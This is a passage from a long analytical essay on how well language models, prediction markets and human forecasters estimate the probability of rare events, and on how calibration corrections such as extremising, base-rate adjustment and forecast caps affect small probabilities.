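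The tournament also doesn't penalize bots for their worst numeric forecasts, as Wilson acknowledges, because Metaculus's system rejects any numeric forecast that puts almost no probability inside the question's allowed range. The system would probably reject the enormous overshoots that ruined some models' averages on the measles data before scoring them. In spring 2026, numeric questions were the only type on which the bot team beat the professionals (by 3.5 points), but there were too few of them to conclude much from that.

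### How well markets price long shots

Markets are the usual standard for judging a model's probabilities, and they are generally a good one. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published the largest study of their calibration so far in *PNAS* in October 2026, after a preprint called *The knowability of the future*. They checked 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years, twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. They describe the probabilities as "overall highly calibrated" in the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) reproduces in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

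Calibration was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Forecasts became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because people got better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. But the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving armed conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections. Conflict and new technology are among the subjects on which governments most want estimates of unlikely dangers.

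In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) argues that calibrated market prices can still be uninformative. In Decker's own comparisons, however, markets consistently had better Brier scores than the alternative forecasts, including a university model of combat deaths. The exception was sports, where the alternative was bookmakers' odds.

Studies of cheap contracts are less favourable. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) analysed more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, each of which pays a dollar if an event happens. Low-priced contracts paid out far less often than buyers needed to break even, and those below 10 cents produced very large average losses. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias. For example, if buyers of 5-cent contracts lose half their money on average, the events happen about 2.5% of the time, half as often as the price implies.

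This is consistent with the finding that markets are well calibrated overall. The difference between 5% and 2.5% is barely visible on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, but it would matter a great deal to an insurer because one probability is twice the other.

Part of the bias comes from the time that traders have to wait for their money. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year, and a savings account pays 4%. A trader who bets against the event at a price q pays 1 − q now and has a 99% chance of getting a dollar at the end of the year. The bet beats the savings account only if

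0.99 / (1 − q) > 1.04

which requires q to be above 4.8%. The price of a 1% risk can therefore stay at 4% without giving anyone a reason to correct it. With a month to go, the threshold is only 1.3%. (Some platforms pay interest on the money in open bets, which weakens the effect.) Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, predicted that long shots would be more overpriced the further away the event was. They confirmed this in a large set of market prices, which were reasonably well calibrated near the end but significantly biased for distant events.

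In May 2026, after an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship, Polymarket's price implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. By the time Scientific American published *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, the price had fallen to 5%, with about $14 million in shares traded. With roughly half a year left, and traders able to earn 4% annual interest elsewhere, we would expect a price of 5% even if those betting against a pandemic believed the chance was 3%. A model that assigned a 3% chance would look too low compared with the market, but could well be the better calibrated of the two.

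### What is known about models below 10%

Few researchers have published results on calibration at low probabilities, and those results seem to conflict. Lu's 2025 study, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found decent calibration below 10% on Metaculus questions and overconfidence at higher probabilities. On Prophet Arena, the benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, models' forecasts were farther from 0% and 100% than the Kalshi market's. On KalshiBench, by contrast, events to which Claude Opus 4.5 gave less than a 10% chance happened more than three times as often as it predicted.

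ForecastBench results are consistent with those from Prophet Arena. Dominus sorted 423,396 forecasts by the market price and found that entrants did worst relative to the market when the price was close to 0 or 100%. If the market's 2% is right, a forecast of 0% has almost the same expected Brier score. A substantial loss to the market on such questions must therefore come mostly from forecasts that were too far from the extremes, such as 15% or 20% for an event the market put at 2%. Among the 90 strongest entries, performance relative to the market varied much less with the price.

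If models give unlikely events more probability than Kalshi does, and Kalshi already gives them too much, then the models' forecasts for those events are much too high. The KalshiBench result suggests the opposite, but both could be true of the same model because the two kinds of study group forecasts differently.

Suppose there are 900 events with a 2% chance and 100 with a 30% chance, and the market prices all of them correctly. A model uses the same two numbers but mistakenly assigns 30% to a tenth of the unlikely events and 2% to 30 of the likelier ones. The model's forecasts average 4.8% on the events the market prices at 2%, so they look too high. But about 3% of the 840 events to which the model assigns 2% happen, so those forecasts are too low. Both results occur because the model can't always tell the two kinds of event apart.

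Someone who relies on a model's forecast usually has no market price to sort by, so the second grouping is the relevant one. Of the results above, only Lu's and the KalshiBench figure use it. The KalshiBench figure is based on 36 forecasts. Lu's study used a few hundred questions in total, and a group that runs from 0 to 10% can look well calibrated even when its 1% forecasts are wrong by a factor of three.

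Newer models get better average scores in tournaments, but no published breakdown seems to compare forecasts below 5% across model generations. We therefore don't know whether events given a 2% chance happen closer to 2% of the time with newer models than with older ones.

ForecastBench has much of the data needed to find out. More than 3,000 of its market questions have resolved, and about half of those had prices near 0 or 100%. Researchers could take every forecast below 5%, treat those above 95% as forecasts below 5% that the event won't happen, group them all by the model's release date, and compare the expected number of events with the actual number. The main obstacle is that they would have to exclude runs in which the model saw a price, and the 30 pairs of runs that Dominus compared with and without prices have fewer than 100 questions each on average. Pooling models of similar age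 would help only partly, because they answered many of the same questions and one unexpected event would count against all of them. For a reliable answer, researchers would need to ask new models, and older models that haven't seen the outcomes, the same few thousand new questions about unlikely events without showing them prices.

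## Correcting forecasts of rare events

Developers of forecasting systems often adjust a model's probabilities before submitting them, and some train the model to give better ones. These corrections can improve a tournament score while making forecasts of rare events worse, because ordinary questions dominate the score.

### Platt scaling and extremising

The most common correction is Platt scaling, which works on odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% has odds of 0.25. The formula is

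corrected odds = e^b × (original odds)^a

The slope a sets how far the probabilities spread out, and the intercept b moves all of them up or down. Developers usually fit both to past forecasts with known outcomes. Extremising means setting a above 1 and b to zero, which moves every probability away from 50%. A slope below 1 moves them toward 50%.

The AIA Forecaster, the system that Alur and colleagues built, always uses a slope of √3 (about 1.73) and no intercept. Earlier research on combining forecasts had proposed this value, and they kept it fixed so as not to fit the correction too closely to their test questions. It has these effects:

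| Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 8.3% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 8 |
| 2% | 0.12% | 17 |
| 1% | 0.035% | 29 |

A developer might choose the slope because it works well on questions between 20% and 80%, where both outcomes occur often. But the relative change grows as the probability falls, so the slope changes forecasts of 1% or 2% proportionally the most, and there are very few events to check those changes against.

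The Brier score barely penalizes a mistaken correction to a rare-event forecast. If an original forecast of 40% was right, changing it to 33% adds 0.0047 to the expected Brier score. If an original forecast of 2% was right, changing it to 0.12% adds only 0.0004, even though the new forecast is too low by a factor of 17. The log score penalizes the second change more, with an expected penalty of 0.038 compared with 0.010 for the first.

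The case for extremising comes from combining forecasters who know different things. Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and two analysts with independent evidence each put it at 20%. Each analyst's evidence divides the odds by four, so together they divide the odds by 16, which gives a probability of about 6%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 20%, which is too cautious. Extremising that average with a slope of √3 lowers it to 8%.

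Now suppose the base rate is 2% and each analyst, again with independent evidence, says 5%. Both have found reasons to think the event is more likely than usual, and the right answer is about 12%. Extremising gives 0.6%. The formula moves forecasts away from 50%, but the evidence should move them away from the base rate. A version that does this is

corrected odds = base odds × (original odds / base odds)^a

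which gives 9.5% here. It is the same as Platt scaling with an intercept of (1 − a) × ln(base odds). Setting the intercept to zero therefore amounts to assuming a base rate of 50%, which is a poor assumption for bank failures.

### Mixed results for extremising

Alur and colleagues tested the correction on 498 ForecastBench questions, using the average of ten forecasts for each. The fixed slope of √3 improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. When they instead fitted the correction to a separate set of forecasting questions, the score was 0.1104, so a correction fitted to one set of questions transferred only partly to another. The improvement came mostly from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%.

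The AIA Forecaster technical report argues that language models hedge, and that rewording the prompt did little to stop it. RLHF tends to make token probabilities more extreme, but the report suggests that it may also teach models to be cautious in the probabilities they write. Hedging by models can't be the whole explanation, though, because the best slope for the superforecasters' median forecasts on the same questions was 1.72, almost exactly the value the AIA Forecaster uses.

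In one of their examples of hedging, OpenAI's o3 had to estimate in July 2024 the chance that César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, so the model estimated a 0.13% chance that it would fall in any given week, or about 0.6% over the month. It then allowed for unknowns and answered 97%, which implies a 3% chance that the record would fall. Extremising turns the 3% into 0.24%. The Paris Olympics took place during that month, so the risk was probably higher than 0.6%, and the corrected 0.24% could easily be less accurate than the original 3%. The record survived, which was likely under either forecast.

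Metaculus's analysis of bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025 also found that Platt scaling improved the Brier score, by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Both improvements were statistically significant. They aren't necessarily evidence for extremising, because Platt scaling can also improve forecasts that were too extreme, with a fitted slope below 1, or too high, with a large intercept.

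*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with the AIA report, found the opposite. Applying the same slope of √3 to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search worsened their Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on 1,587 ForecastBench questions.

The most plausible reason for the conflict is that the AIA Forecaster corrects an average of ten forecasts, while the scores in the newer paper match those of single forecasts (although they are labelled as averages in one appendix). Suppose a model forecasts 1% in nine runs, but misreads the question in a tenth and forecasts 50%. The average is 5.9%, and extremising lowers it to 0.8%, close to the other nine forecasts. A single forecast of 1% has no such distortion, but extremising still lowers it to 0.035%. Averaging ten runs improved the GPT-5.1 score to 0.1417, so a useful next test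 would be to apply the correction to that average.

The models differ too, and GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3. Yuan and colleagues tested only a slope of √3, and a milder one might have helped. The difference of 0.0025 could also be due to chance, because they tested whether their own method beat each alternative but not whether extremised forecasts were worse than uncorrected ones.

Neither paper shows whether extremising helps below 5%, but this would be fairly easy to test. Suppose researchers collected 200 independent events to which a model assigned a probability of about 2%. If the original forecasts are right, about four of the events should happen, and there is less than a 2% chance that none does. If the corrected forecasts of 0.12% are right, there is a 79% chance that none does.

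### Corrections that use the base rate

A different correction suits cases where events were much more common in the data used to build a forecasting method than they are where someone applies it. Researchers who study wars, for example, may collect every war but only a sample of peaceful years. Gary King and Langche Zeng set out the remedy, known as prior correction, in a 2001 paper on rare events:

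corrected odds = original odds × (true base odds / sample base odds)

Suppose that 40% of the cases in the sample are "yes", compared with 1% in the world, and the model gives one case a 10% probability of being "yes". With a base rate of 40%, a forecast of 10% means that the evidence divides the odds of the event by six. Applying the same evidence to a base rate of 1% gives odds of 0.111 × (0.0101 / 0.667) = 0.0017, or a probability of about 0.17%. This correction assumes that the "yes" cases in the sample resemble those in the world, and likewise for the "no" cases.

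Prior correction can go badly wrong with language models, because nobody fitted them to a sample with a known share of "yes" cases. A model may have already started from the 1% base rate and raised its forecast to 10% because of alarming news about a particular bank. Correcting that forecast to 0.17% would count the base rate twice and imply that the bank is safer than average. The method is safer for a Platt correction that a developer fitted to tournament questions, where the share of "yes" outcomes is known. Developers can check whether a correction is needed by comparing a model's average forecast for a class of events with the base rate. If forecasts of bank failure already average 1%, they need no shift.

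Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used a correction that learns such shifts from data. It is a hierarchical form of Platt scaling, in which all questions share a slope and an intercept but each source of questions, such as Polymarket or a database of economic statistics, also has its own offset δ:

corrected odds = e^(b + δ) × (original odds)^a

The fitting procedure adds a penalty of δ² for each source, which keeps the correction for a source with few questions close to the shared correction. This protects against noise but also slows learning about rare events. Suppose the shared correction gives 10% to every question from some source, and none of the first 100 events happens. If the penalty is added to the total log score, the best offset lowers the forecasts only to about 2.7%. After 1,000 questions without an event, the forecasts would fall to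 about 0.6%.

An offset for each source can also be too broad. Murphy lists base rates for several types of ForecastBench question. The Wikipedia types include chess players' ratings rising by at least 1% (a base rate of 1%) and swimming records surviving (99%). A single Wikipedia offset would move forecasts for both in the same direction. For rare events, an offset for each type of question makes more sense.

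The measured benefits were small. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points on an unadjusted version of ForecastBench's index, and the hierarchical version added 0.98. Without market prices in the prompt, the gains were 1.48 and 1.80. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically clear gain in the overall score. These tests may even have overstated the correction's benefit, because forecasts of the same question for different dates could appear in both the fitting data and the test data.

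A correction can also depend on the question's content. Dai and colleagues trained a small, one-billion-parameter language model to read a question and another model's forecast, then output a corrected probability. Unlike Platt scaling, this model can treat a 2% forecast about a vaccine differently from a 2% forecast about a share price. The researchers trained it on 7,824 resolved questions and human forecasts of the same events, and its forecasts were generally better calibrated than those produced by traditional corrections.

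Human forecasts could be especially valuable for rare events, because a crowd's forecast of 2% is informative even when the event doesn't happen. But Dai and colleagues sorted the human forecasts into bins one percentage point wide, which don't distinguish 0.1% from 0.9%. They also used Polymarket prices from the whole life of each market. If an event doesn't happen, its price usually falls toward zero before the market closes, so the later prices partly reveal the outcome. A correction fitted to them could make forecasts too low.

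Some errors are visible before any outcome is known. If a model gives 5% to each of 30 candidates for one job, the probabilities add up to 150%, so they must be too high on average. Yuan and colleagues generated groups of mutually exclusive outcomes that covered every possibility and found that the sums of GPT-5.1's probabilities missed 100% by a root mean square error of about 47 percentage points. Making the smallest changes that removed all such contradictions improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A model they trained to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind each one improved it by 9.3%. They didn't report results for unlikely events separately, but this check is well suited to such events because it can expose inflated small probabilities without waiting for thousands of outcomes.

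### Capping extreme forecasts

Many developers limit how extreme a forecast can be, for example by replacing anything below 1% with 1%. In Metaculus's survey of bot makers from its autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of prize winners used such a cap. The share was 47% among the top 15 winners and 29% among the bottom half. Capping correlated with the winners' scores more strongly than any other practice in that comparison (correlation +0.48, p = 0.005). The survey can't show that caps caused the better scores, because careful developers may use caps and also do other things well.

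However, there is good reason to expect a cap to help. Under Metaculus's logarithmic scoring, lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% gains 0.9 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 230 points if it does. The change raises the average score only if fewer than about 0.4% of such events happen.

Bots also misread questions. Suppose a bot gives each of 100 events a 0.1% chance and is right about 98 of them, but it has misunderstood the other two, which really have a 50% chance. The true average chance is then 1.1%. A cap that raises each forecast to 1% brings the average forecast close to that figure and lowers the expected log score from 0.077 to 0.061.

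But if a cap keeps forecasts from going below 1%, no forecast for a rarer event can be correct. An insurer who covers 10,000 independent events, each with a chance of one in 10,000, should expect one claim, but forecasts of 1% imply 100. The cap also gives the same forecast for a risk of one in 200 as for a risk of one in 100,000, and that difference might determine whether a regulator approves a chemical plant.

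Tournament scores barely penalise developers for raising forecasts below 2% to 2%, as Murphy did, because a 2% forecast for something that never happens adds only 0.0004 to the Brier score. Murphy's system applies this limit to each run before the calibration step. Platt scaling can then lower a 2% forecast, but it can't recover whether the original forecast was 1% or 0.01%. Developers who want to use the same system for rare risks should store the original forecasts. The limit guards against the model misunderstanding the question, so checking for misunderstandings could also reduce the need for it.

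### Rewarding calibrated confidence

All of these corrections leave the model itself unchanged. The alternative is to reward calibrated probabilities during training. The usual right-or-wrong reward pays as much for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer and used the reward

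c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score.

If a model's reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty, its expected reward is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the model's best choice is to state a confidence of q = p, which makes the expected penalty p(1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence avoids the penalty, but the reward is also zero.

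This guarantee fails if the log score replaces the Brier score. If the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the reward favors the wrong answer. By this formula, the same is true whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. The table compares the calibration reward with ordinary training, and with a second model trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right:

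| Method | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, and its benefits extended to new kinds of question, although an error of 0.21 is still large. Sarfati and colleagues describe a later method, DCPO, that trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately because the two goals can conflict.

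These experiments measured confidence in answers, not probabilities of rare events, and the reward gives a model little incentive to get small probabilities right. Suppose a model answers "no" to a question about an event with a 2% chance. Stating 100% confidence instead of 98% lowers its expected reward by 0.0004. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% instead of 60% lowers it by 0.16, 400 times as much. Training could therefore remove most ordinary overconfidence but leave the model saying that unlikely events can't happen.

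The log score gives a stronger incentive at low probabilities, and its problem with deliberate mistakes disappears when the question specifies the event and the model states only a probability. Dai and colleagues mention one group that used it to train a forecasting model on such yes-or-no questions. But a single surprise can produce a very large penalty, which could make training unstable.

### Training on resolved questions

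Developers can apply the same idea directly to forecasting by having a model answer questions about real events and rewarding it once the outcomes are known. Results so far are encouraging on average. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a review of this work, reports that a model with 14 billion parameters matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. Another project generated tens of thousands of questions from news articles and rewarded accuracy and a good Brier score, but its developers haven't tested the model against expert forecasters in a tournament.

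The choice of score matters even among proper scores. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained with five different proper scores on questions about news events 7 to 90 days ahead. All five reward honest probabilities in theory, but the resulting models differed in calibration and in how they used the probability scale. Two of the scores belong to the beta family, whose members can put extra weight on errors at chosen probabilities. A developer who cares about risks of 1% could therefore pick a score that gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, provided the training procedure doesn't undo that weighting, as the scaling step in standard GRPO can.

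Training sets may also contain too few rare events to learn from. Suppose a developer has 30,000 resolved questions, and a tenth of them concern events with a 1% chance. About 30 of those events will have happened, which is enough to estimate their average rate to within roughly 20%, but too few to estimate separate rates for coups, bank failures and epidemics. Xu et al. also warn that resolved questions may appear in the model's earlier training text. A model that has memorized the outcomes would earn the highest reward by stating probabilities near 0 and 100%, and it might keep doing so on new questions whose outcomes it doesn't know.

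No published result appears to compare calibration at probabilities below 5% before and after this kind of training. A lower average calibration error doesn't show whether calibration improved in that range.

Training on market prices instead of outcomes can provide more information from each question. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learned better from the prices of heavily traded markets, and suggests that noisy outcomes held back earlier attempts. The advantage could be large for rare events. The outcome of an event with a 2% chance is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. A price that is typically within two points of the true chance is therefore about as informative as 50 outcomes of similar events. But a model trained on prices also learns the market's mistakes, such as the overpricing of long shots on Kalshi.

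## Relying on a capable model for tail questions

How much an error in a small probability matters depends on the decision someone makes with it. Suppose a factory owner can rent a flood barrier for $1 million a year, and a flood would otherwise cause $50 million of damage. If the barrier would prevent all the damage, it is worth renting when the yearly chance of a flood is above

cost / loss = 1 / 50 = 2%

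A model puts the chance of the event at 0.5% a year, for an expected annual loss of $250,000, so the owner doesn't rent the barrier. If the true chance is 5%, the expected annual loss is $2.5 million, and not renting costs the owner an average of $1.5 million a year more than renting.

The same tenfold error wouldn't change the owner's decision if a flood caused only $10 million of damage. The threshold would then be 10%, and the barrier wouldn't be worth its price at either 0.5% or 5%. If the damage were $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the owner should rent the barrier at either probability. The error is also harmless when only the ranking matters. A government that can afford to reinforce 100 of its 5,000 dams will choose the same 100 if a model makes every probability ten times too low. Models are better suited to ranking, since Ren and colleagues found that they often rank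 cases well even when their probabilities are consistently too high or too low.

Doubts about a forecast can justify protection even if the forecast is probably right. If the factory owner thinks the true chance is either 0.5% or 5%, the barrier is worth renting when 5% has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, because the weighted average then exceeds 2%. The owner therefore needs to know how far to trust the model's small probabilities.

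### Why success on common questions is weak evidence

A good record on common questions can't distinguish two models that agree on those questions but differ tenfold on rare ones. Only rare questions can, and most of them provide little evidence because the event usually doesn't happen. If one model gives an event a 5% chance and another gives it 0.5%, the event happening favours the first model by ten to one, while the event not happening favours the second by only 1.05 to one. It therefore takes about 50 non-events to offset a single event.

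A model can be well calibrated in the middle of a distribution and poorly calibrated in the tail. *t₀* (2026) describes a model that forecasts numerical series. Its middle range, from the 10% to the 90% quantile, contained 79.8% of outcomes, very close to the correct 80%. But the model produces only five quantiles, and its software returned the nearest of these when users requested a more extreme one. As a result, 10.9% of outcomes fell below what it gave as the 1% quantile. Extrapolating beyond the five quantiles made this error about sixteen times smaller. Another model, Chronos-2, had accurate extreme quantiles even though its middle range contained only 74.4% of outcomes, so someone who compared the two models on their middle ranges would have misjudged their tails.

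Banks face a similar problem when they set limits that daily losses should exceed only 1% or 5% of the time. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (2026) finds that tests at the two levels can give different results for the same forecasts, and recommends testing at the level the bank intends to use.

The best evidence would be many resolved cases similar to the one at hand. When there are too few, researchers can use simulations, such as the Freeciv games. They can run a simulation thousands of times from the same starting position and compare how often the event occurs with the model's estimate of 0.5%. The result applies to reality only as far as the simulation resembles it.

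Researchers can also check a model's forecasts for the components of a rare event. Suppose an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, each with a 10% chance, so the chance of an accident is 0.1%. A few hundred cases are enough to test a forecast of 10%, whereas testing the 0.1% directly would take thousands. But errors in the component forecasts multiply, so a model that gives each safeguard a 5% chance of failing implies a 0.0125% chance of an accident, which is eight times too low.

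Calibrated estimates for each component also don't guarantee a calibrated estimate for the whole system, because failures can share a cause. If two pumps each have a 1% chance of breaking down independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. Adding a 0.1% chance of a power cut that stops both pumps raises that to about 0.11%, eleven times as high, but raises each pump's failure rate only from 1% to about 1.1%.

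### Rare diseases and epidemics

Medicine comes closest to having enough similar cases. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained models on the records of 118 million patients. The models work like language models but predict the next medical event, such as a diagnosis or a prescription, instead of the next word. To estimate a patient's risk of a disease, the researchers had a model continue the patient's record many times and counted how often the disease appeared.

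One test covered six diseases that each developed in fewer than 1.5% of patients within two years. Larger models ranked patients' risk better for most of them. On five of the six, the largest model, with a billion parameters, had a lower AUC than models trained specifically for the task. It beat those models on all six by a measure that focuses on how many of the flagged patients develop the disease. Neither measure shows whether a predicted 1% should have been 3%. The researchers did check calibration for the number of hospital, emergency and office visits in the next year, and the expected calibration error fell as the models grew. That result supports the claim that scale helps, but it doesn't cover rare diseases.

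Because this method counts repeated samples, its estimates of small probabilities are coarse. The researchers generated 60 continuations per patient, so the lowest nonzero estimate was 1/60, or 1.7%, higher than the average risk of any of the six diseases. A patient with a true risk of 0.5% would get an estimate of zero about 74% of the time and at least 1.7% otherwise. Waxler and colleagues found that predictions of these rare diseases were particularly sensitive to the number of continuations.

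A larger successor changed the results for rare diseases very little. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 4.3 billion parameters and about twice the training compute. For six diseases, including dementia and heart attack, the AUC changed by between −1.7% and +1.9%. The new model predicted laboratory results much better, with average errors 18% to 46% smaller. Its predecessor had sorted results into ten equal groups, so a mildly raised value and a critical one could fall in the same group. The new model uses 30 groups, and the outermost ones each hold only 0.1% of results. The researchers note that their comparison can't separate the effect of this change from the effects of scale and training.

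They also added predictions of death and published calibration curves for them. But deaths at home are often missing from the records, so a model that matches the recorded rate may understate the true rate. They left out the disease predictions for children under two because too few developed the diseases for a reliable test. They say their results don't establish that the estimates are calibrated risks for individual patients.

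General-purpose language models have a weaker record in medicine. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) asked leading models to predict how long cancer patients would live. The models came close to traditional statistical methods, but their predicted distributions failed a calibration test in most combinations of model, cancer and patient group.

Results were better when a language model supplied one part of an epidemic forecast. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), the GABLE system used language models to estimate how much people would mix in the coming week. A conventional epidemic model calculated the resulting infections, which the language models then used to estimate the following week's contacts. GABLE's 95% intervals for forecasts up to four weeks ahead contained 96.2% of outcomes, compared with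 71.2% to 82.7% for the reference methods. This arrangement may prevent the extreme overshoots that Merrill and colleagues found, because infections in an epidemic model can't keep growing exponentially once there are few people left to infect.

However, the test covered a single epidemic wave, and the forecasts overlapped. Coverage also combines misses above and below the interval. If all of them were above it, outcomes exceeded the upper limit 3.8% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%.

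### Scalable Delphi

Many risk assessments lack a large set of past cases, so they rely on expert judgement. In the Delphi method, experts estimate a quantity independently and give their reasons. A mediator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models for every role, including a panel of five experts with different invented backgrounds. The panel's estimates, such as the chance that an attacker gets past a particular defence, are meant as inputs to a larger risk model.

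Nobody can observe the true values of most such quantities, so Lorenz and Fritz tested calibration on a proxy, AI agents' success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one agent's rate and had the panel estimate it from descriptions of the agents and the other agents' results, in a single round without the mediator. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the expected calibration error was 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, and the correlation between estimated and actual rates was at least 0.91.

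These are good results for ordinary success rates, which ranged from 0% to 93%, but they are weak evidence about risks near 1%. Single estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The factory owner's model estimated 0.5% when the truth was 5%, an error of 4.5 points, so an error that ruins that decision would be typical in these results.

On one benchmark, CyberGym, seven of the 23 agents solved fewer than 5% of the 1,507 tasks, and the weakest solved 0.1%. Researchers could use the data to compare these seven agents' estimated and actual success rates as ratios, although even a 1% success rate on a repeated task differs from a 1% chance of a catastrophe.

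Forecasting a catastrophe also usually requires extrapolation. In the proxy test, the panel could place the hidden agent between others whose results it saw. On CyberGym, the largest deviation came where the hidden agent was better than all the others. The same difficulty appeared when Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies of human experts. The language models' estimates were close to the experts' near known baselines but diverged in scenarios further from those baselines. In the most extreme scenario of a ransomware study, the median estimates of the number of attackers were 30 for the human experts, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1.

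The panel's uncertainty ranges were too narrow and contained the true success rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Agreement within a panel isn't reassuring either. In the ransomware study, discussion reduced the average difference between experts running on the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5, but reduced the difference between models only from 4.8 to 4.4.

Discussion can also remove a correct minority view. On a question about ransom sizes, four of the five Claude experts misread the question and started from about $165,000. The fifth correctly started from about $550,000, but cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after finding that it was an outlier. Rewording the question fixed the misreading. For rare risks, keeping the first-round estimates and asking more than one model makes sense, because the one panelist that identifies a serious danger may be right.

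### Questions that may never resolve

If an expert says that a reactor design has a one-in-100,000 chance of a meltdown each year, decades without a meltdown will barely test the claim. Some questions can't resolve, such as how likely an attack would have been to succeed if the attacker had used a better AI system. Lorenz and Fritz therefore look for signs that an estimator is unreliable. A reliable estimator should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve when it gets relevant evidence. The language models clearly passed the second test. On two of the benchmarks, their estimates were worse than useless when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, but became accurate once the names were restored. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that passing such tests doesn't conclusively prove that an estimator is reliable.

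Checks for logical consistency, such as whether the probabilities of rival candidates add up to 100%, don't require known outcomes. They can also compare forecasts over different time spans. A constant risk of 0.5% a year implies a 4.9% risk over ten years, so a model's forecasts of 0.5% for one year and 1% for ten can't both be right unless the risk falls sharply after the first year.

A consistent set of forecasts can still be badly calibrated. If the true chances of floods above two and three metres are 5% and 1%, a model that gives 0.5% and 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten on both, but its forecasts don't contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues found that removing contradictions does not always improve accuracy. Making the smallest changes that removed every contradiction slightly improved the Brier score. Having a language model without extra training reconcile the forecasts also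 removed every contradiction but made the score 4.0% worse. Averaging ten runs improved the score more than either method, even though it reduced violations of the rule that probabilities must add up to 100% by only 42%.

Getting the same answer repeatedly is even weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues raised the temperature, the models' descriptions of probabilities became much less repeatable but slightly better calibrated.

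### The human alternative

A fair comparison is with people, whose record of estimating rare risks is also thin. One well-known recent surprise comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

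One such surprise doesn't prove that the superforecasters were miscalibrated. If they gave 2.3% to 43 unrelated events, we would expect about one to happen. But the result does favour the experts' forecast over theirs, by a factor of about 3.7 (8.6% to 2.3%).

The superforecasters also underestimated AI on three other benchmarks. On average across all four, they gave the actual outcome a probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave it 24.6%. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four depended on how quickly AI improved, so anyone who misjudged that would probably have been wrong about all of them. The results are therefore good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but much weaker evidence that they underestimate rare events in general.

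Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises earlier research finding that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events.

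Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by the time of the follow-up. On those, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule would be useless to someone buying flood protection, since it would always predict no flood. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

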